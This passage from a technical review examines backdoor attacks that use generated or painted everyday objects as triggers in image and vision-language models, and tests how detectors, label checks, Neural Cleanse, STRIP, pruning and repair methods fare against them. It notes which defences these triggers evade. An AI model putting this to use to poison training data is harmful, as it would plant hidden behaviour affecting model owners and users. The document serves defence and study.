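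No one appears to have measured whether a trigger that reached a classifier through a generator still works in the physical world. Pan and colleagues, Lu and colleagues and the study of invisible triggers tested only image files, and the supplement to Al Nahian and colleagues' paper describes no test with a camera. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' print test, in which printing destroyed most faint patterns, but those attacks poisoned the data directly.

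The invisible trigger may be harder to blur away than most. Stable Diffusion's compression stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a few numbers, so changing those numbers affects whole blocks instead of single pixels. But the pattern depends on the picture, so an attacker would have to alter a finished photograph and print all of it.

Al Nahian and colleagues' patch is the most likely to work in front of a camera, because it is visible and survives compression. It would be awkwardly large, though. A square patch that covers 6% of the picture is about a quarter as wide as the scene, or half a metre across in a scene two metres wide. A real object such as a tennis ball might be more practical, but none of these studies trained a generator to add one.

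## Can people or defences detect generated triggers?

People can't reliably tell well-edited pictures from real photographs, and detectors of generated images miss nearly all the edited ones. The wrong labels on those pictures should be much easier to find, but the studies of painted objects don't test this. Some repair methods remove most of the backdoor after a model has learned it, but they usually lower clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points.

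### Forty people and twenty dogs in harnesses

Wang and colleagues mixed ten edited pictures with ten real photographs, all showing dogs in a harness. They explained the attacks to 40 participants, who then judged whether each picture was poisoned. For the older attacks, participants compared ten pictures containing the trigger with ten clean ones.

| Trigger | Poisoned pictures judged clean | Clean pictures judged poisoned | Average error |
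|---|---|---|---|
| Painted harness (VSSC) | 58.5 | 44.0 | 51.3 |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 42.3 | 28.5 | 35.4 |
| Hidden message (SSBA) | 33.8 | 34.8 | 34.3 |
| Coarser colours (BPP) | 13.8 | 29.0 | 21.4 |
| Faint Hello Kitty (Blended) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

*Per cent of answers. Guessing would give an average error of 50%.*

Participants labelled 41.5% of the edited pictures and 44% of the real photographs as poisoned. With 400 answers for each type of image, that difference could easily be chance, so they were guessing. They were better at detecting even WaNet and SSBA triggers, which are meant to be invisible.

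Ten edited pictures of one object are a small sample, and the researchers don't explain how they picked them. A harness on a dog is also an easy case. The red flowers on vehicles, some of which looked out of place, would probably have fooled fewer people.

### The labels give more away than the pictures

The participants judged only the pictures and not their labels. The actual attack labels every one of those dogs "Maltese dog", whatever its breed. This puts all the poisoned images in one class, as with the garbage-truck captions in the previous section.

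The dog dataset has 15 breeds with 1,300 training photographs each. At a 5% poisoning rate, 975 pictures of other breeds join the 1,300 real Maltese pictures, so 43% of the class is mislabelled. The class also grows by 75%, while the others shrink. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the same rate would add about 65,000 mislabelled pictures to roughly 1,300 real ones, making 98% of the class mislabelled. More realistic triggers don't help the attacker here. A dataset owner who opens that folder will find the problem, although it might take longer for someone who doesn't know dog breeds.

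A program can do this check too. Both object pipelines already rely on models that can interpret pictures, and a defender can ask the same kind of model whether a picture shows a Maltese dog. Wang and colleagues cite VDC, a 2024 defence that looks for disagreement between pictures and labels, but they didn't include it in the five defences they tested, although two of them helped to write it. The best evidence that such a check works is in the previous section, where one almost stopped a poisoned generator that added an ordinary patch. A patch designed to mislead such checks got past it, but a painted tennis ball isn't designed to mislead them.

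Label checks don't stop clean-label attacks, because the labels are correct. *CBV* (2026) uses diffusion models to make clean-label poisoned data for vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The attacker only has to publish the dataset and wait for someone to train on it. The attack with altered pictures of a chief executive would also pass a label check.

### Detectors of generated images

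Liao and colleagues ran three detectors of generated images on their poisoned road scenes. UniDetection uses features from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to find inconsistencies. LGrad detects local artefacts in the gradients of an image network. DIRE measures how closely a diffusion model can reproduce a picture, because diffusion models reproduce generated pictures more closely than real ones.

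| Detector | City roads (CULane) | Highways (TuSimple) |
|---|---|---|
| UniDetection | 2.72 | 0.23 |
| LGrad | 1.76 | 0.51 |
| DIRE | 0.56 | 0.04 |

*Per cent of poisoned images that each detector caught.*

The paper gives the detectors' accuracy on clean images only as "over 90%", so they may have flagged up to a tenth of the clean images, which would be a larger share than they flagged of the poisoned ones. On these figures, the owner cannot use a flag to tell whether an image is poisoned.

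Liao and colleagues point out that their method changes only 0.17% of the picture, a mask of 40 by 40 pixels in an image of 1,640 by 590. But size can't be the whole explanation, because UniDetection caught 59% of the city pictures poisoned by BadLANE, an older attack that scatters 900 mud-coloured pixels over a small patch of road. The detector seems to respond to scattered pixels but not to smoothly painted mud.

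All three detectors classify a whole picture as generated or not. A detector trained to find small edits within a real photograph would be a better match for this attack, but the researchers didn't try one, so whether it would do better is unknown. It might also detect signs of editing outside the mud, because the editing method runs some denoising steps on the whole picture, which could leave faint traces elsewhere.

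They also asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to look for visual anomalies in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the images with cones and 3% of those with mud. This isn't surprising, since a cone is a normal thing to see on a road. The error is in the label, which places every lane 60 pixels from its position in the image. Drawing the labelled lanes on the image would make the error obvious.

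Counting objects could also help. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 of their clean images. They report that 177 poisoned images make up 1% of the training data, so an attack at 10% would add about 1,770 images with cones. No single image would look suspicious, but an object detector run over the whole dataset would find about 15 times as many cones as in the clean data, most of them next to misplaced lanes.

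Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense*, automate the search for triggers in training data. Their system, DBOM, learns to recognise the trigger in an image separately from the image's subject. If it has learned a square patch from stop signs, it can also recognise the patch on a yield sign, a combination it has not seen before. They report that DBOM reliably detects poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs.

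DBOM recombines known triggers, so it needs prior examples of the trigger or of something close to it. A new kind of patch may resemble an old one, but any everyday object could be the next trigger. It is also unclear how to separate the trigger from the subject when the trigger is a tennis ball, which could be its own class in another dataset.

### Why a tennis ball is harder to find than a white square

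If the owner has only the finished model, the usual approach is to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour. Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, searches for the smallest pattern that turns pictures of anything into a given class, and repeats this for every class. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller pattern than the rest, because the trigger works as a shortcut. The method measures how far a class stands out with an anomaly index:

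anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

The constant puts the result on roughly the same scale as standard deviations. In a made-up example, the search needs 90, 100, 110 and 120 pixels for four ordinary classes and 20 pixels for "dog". The median is 100 and the median distance from it is 10. Multiplying that distance by the constant gives 14.8, so "dog" has an index of 80 / 14.8 = 5.4. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as suspicious.

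This works well for a white square that is always in the same corner. A painted tennis ball changes size, position and lighting from picture to picture, so there may be no small fixed pattern that imitates it in all of them. If the best pattern for "dog" took 80 pixels, the index would be only 1.3, and the model would pass. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues likewise report that tools that reconstruct triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that differ between images.

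Yang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on their own attack. They report that it exposed the models trained on fully generated pictures but not those trained on edited ones. However, they write that an anomaly index below 2 indicates a backdoor, when it is an index above 2 that does. The result stands if this is only a slip in the wording, but if they applied the rule as written, the two verdicts are swapped.

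The researchers suggest that triggers in generated pictures are easier to detect because they are larger. But Neural Cleanse looks for unusually small patterns, so larger triggers should normally be harder for it to find. The model also had only five classes, which is very few for deciding what counts as an outlier. Someone would have to repeat the test before drawing a conclusion about either kind of picture.

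They also tried STRIP, which checks pictures as they arrive. It blends each one with several clean pictures and measures how much the model's answers vary, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to class i. If the model spreads its answer evenly over five classes, H is 2.3 bits. If a strong trigger forces the answer "dog" through every blend, H is close to zero, and STRIP raises an alarm. With Yang and colleagues' triggers, the entropy was about the same as for clean pictures. A high-contrast patch can survive blending, but a small tennis ball fades into whatever picture lies on top of it, and the trigger then stops working.

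These problems aren't specific to diffusion models. The 2020 face-recognition study used real photographs of real objects and, according to Yang and colleagues, found that most defences detected its attacks only about 40% of the time.

### A search through a catalogue of hats and glasses

Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, designed a defence for object triggers. It first looks for a pattern v that, when added to clean faces x, makes the model answer with a suspected target t. The search minimises the average of

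ℓ(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · ‖v‖₁

The first term is small when the pattern works. The second, total variation, penalises edges and so favours smooth shapes over speckle. The third keeps the pattern from spreading over the whole face. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The result doesn't look like a real object, so the program takes each accessory from a catalogue of 50, pastes it where it best matches the pattern, and tests whether it sets off the backdoor.

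The researchers trained 50 networks, each with a different accessory as the trigger. For 74% of them, the program's top five included an accessory of the right kind and colour. A simpler search, which skipped the first step and pasted every accessory at many positions, succeeded for 56%. Without the penalty on edges, the full method succeeded for 66%. When the researchers added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the full method still succeeded for 68%, while the simpler search fell to 38%.

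Deciding whether a network has a backdoor at all is harder. At the chosen threshold, the method caught 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged half of the clean ones. According to the paper, this test used ten networks of each kind, but a rate of 94% isn't possible with ten. That rate would match 47 of the 50 backdoored networks.

Raj and colleagues argue that the false alarms reveal accidental backdoors, accessories that happen to push a clean network towards one person. They may be right, but this doesn't help an owner decide which models to reject. If one model in 100 had a deliberate backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged models would have one.

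The catalogue also contained, in similar colours, the same five types of accessory that the attacks pasted digitally onto faces. For ordinary scenes, a defender would need a much longer list of objects and a way to place each one convincingly, and a diffusion pipeline provides both.

*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) presents CleanSight, which tries to protect a model while it is in use. It needs no retraining and works on the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly the model draws on each part of its input, instead of cleaning the pixels. It would be worth testing CleanSight on the driving models that recommend acceleration when a red balloon appears.

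### Repairing the model

Wang and colleagues tried five repair methods on their dog classifiers:

- **Anti-backdoor learning (ABL)** picks out the training images that the model learns suspiciously fast, then trains the model to forget them.
- **Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP)** disturbs the weights slightly to find the neurons most likely to cause errors, and removes those.
- **DDE** removes neurons whose signals have an unusual distribution.
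- **Fine-pruning** removes neurons that stay quiet on clean images, then trains the model a little more on clean data.
- **i-BAU** alternates between finding a pattern that fools the model and training the model to ignore it.

| Defence | Red flower: attack success | Red flower: clean accuracy | Harness: attack success | Harness: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.7 | 89.2 | 89.7 | 90.1 |
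| ABL | 64.7 | 82.9 | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| ANP | 16.2 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 85.7 |
| DDE | 87.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 | 89.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 18.4 | 80.7 | 26.5 | 79.5 |
| i-BAU | 16.4 | 81.9 | 1.4 | 79.2 |

*Per cent, for ResNet-18 at a poisoning rate of 5%. All test images are digital.*

The painted triggers resist defences better than a simple patch, whose attack success all five methods cut to between 0% and 6% (2% for ABL). But fine-pruning and i-BAU both worked quite well against the painted objects, and i-BAU almost eliminated the harness backdoor. Removing most of the attack lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points.

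Even then, the model doesn't fully recover. After i-BAU, it gave the attacker's label to 1.4% of the pictures with a harness, but it labelled only 51% of them correctly, compared with 79% of clean pictures. The harness still causes errors, which in some uses would be nearly as harmful as the attacker's label.

The other studies report poorer results from pruning. In the lane attack, Liao and colleagues removed 50 of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer, which lowered attack success only from 74.2% to 73.7%. Removing 400 lowered it to 15.9%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 74% to 21%. In *DiffPhysBA*, pruning also lowered both attack success and performance on clean data. In Yang and colleagues' test, the backdoor survived the removal of a large number of neurons.

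Pruning relies on the backdoor having its own neurons, which stay quiet until the trigger appears. That was true of the stickers in *BadNets*. But a network trained on thousands of ordinary photographs already has neurons that respond to petals, red things and round things, and a flower backdoor can reuse them. These neurons are also active on clean pictures, so pruning the quiet ones would miss them. Fine-pruning worked better for Wang and colleagues than for Yang and colleagues, who describe only the pruning step, and the extra training may explain the difference. But when Liao and colleagues retrained their lane model on clean data for 50 epochs, attack success fell only to 63.7%.

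### Distillation and causality-inspired training

Neural attention distillation retrains a copy of the suspect model on a small set of clean images, then trains the original to respond to the same parts of a picture as the copy does. Yang and colleagues found that this defence helped much more with edited pictures than with generated ones.

| Trigger and training pictures | Attack success before | After | Clean accuracy before | After |
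|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book, edited | 76–77 | 39.86 | 93 | 92.00 |
| Tennis ball, edited | 77–80 | 62.40 | 94–95 | 91.87 |
| Book, generated | 97–98 | 89.70 | about 100 | 99.93 |
| Tennis ball, generated | 88–90 | 77.87 | about 100 | 99.93 |

*Per cent, on digital images. The "before" ranges cover all the poisoning rates in the main experiments, because the paper doesn't state the rate for this test.*

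The comparison is hard to interpret without the poisoning rate. The main experiments used 5% or 10% for edited pictures but up to 50% for generated ones. A backdoor trained on ten times as many examples could well be harder to remove. The generated triggers were also larger. The models trained on generated pictures did so badly on real photographs that few owners would keep and repair them.

Causality-inspired backdoor defence changes the training itself. It relies on the observation that models usually learn a backdoor faster than the real task. It first trains one model briefly, so that the model learns mainly the backdoor. It then trains a second model on the task while pushing that model's internal features away from those of the first.

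*DiffPhysBA* tested this with photographs of the real purple bag. It is the only repair result here that uses a real object. Across two re-identification models and two training collections, attack success with the real bag fell by 3 to 8 points and stayed between 67% and 87%. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 6 points. The paper attributes this to the bag's similarity to ordinary pedestrian features, which would make the backdoor no faster to learn than the real task. The 20% poisoning rate could also matter, because it is hard for any method to treat so many training pictures as exceptions.

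### Who ran the tests?

The researchers who built these attacks also ran nearly all of the tests, mostly with defences published between 2018 and 2023. They have a reason to include well-known defences but little reason to spend weeks adjusting them to painted objects. No independent test of these pipelines appears to have been published. Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against attackers who adapt to them. Generated triggers have also not been tested against defenders who know that the trigger is probably an everyday object and adapt their defences accordingly.

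### What an owner can do

Someone who downloads a public dataset should first compare the files' checksums with those of the publisher's originals. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one pixel does, so the comparison catches every edited picture, however natural it looks. This doesn't work for new data from outside contributors, or for a dataset that an attacker poisoned before publishing it as bait.

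The easiest checks on a training set are to measure the size of each class and look through any class that has grown. A vision-language model can then compare each picture with its label, and an object detector can count which objects keep appearing with which label. Another warning sign is an object that keeps appearing in pictures made by a generator trained on the data. Clean-label attacks can pass all of these checks, so it also matters who supplied the data.

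An owner who has only the finished model can use the attackers' tools for a search like the one by Raj and colleagues. A language model lists everyday objects that someone could carry or leave in front of the camera, an image editing model paints each one into clean test photographs, and the owner counts how often the model's prediction switches to one particular class. At six seconds per picture, 50 objects in 100 photographs each would take a little over eight hours. The owner should run the same pictures through a second model trained on different data, because some objects will change a clean model's predictions too. None of these studies tried this, and the search would miss any object that isn't on the list.

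If an object looks suspicious, the owner should test the model on photographs of the real object before and after any repair to the model, since a trigger's success in edited pictures is a weak predictor of its success as a real object. Retraining on cleaned data is safer than repair when the data are available. Otherwise, it may help to try several of the repair methods in the table, because ANP removed most of the flower backdoor but the harness trigger still worked 60% of the time.

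A backdoor can still be discovered while a model is in use. When a camera system makes a strange mistake, a heat map can show which part of the picture led to the answer. Wang and colleagues found that their models' heat maps stayed on the red flower even after printing and photographing. They present this as a strength of the attack, but it also means that the owner could identify the trigger from a single saved picture of a failure.
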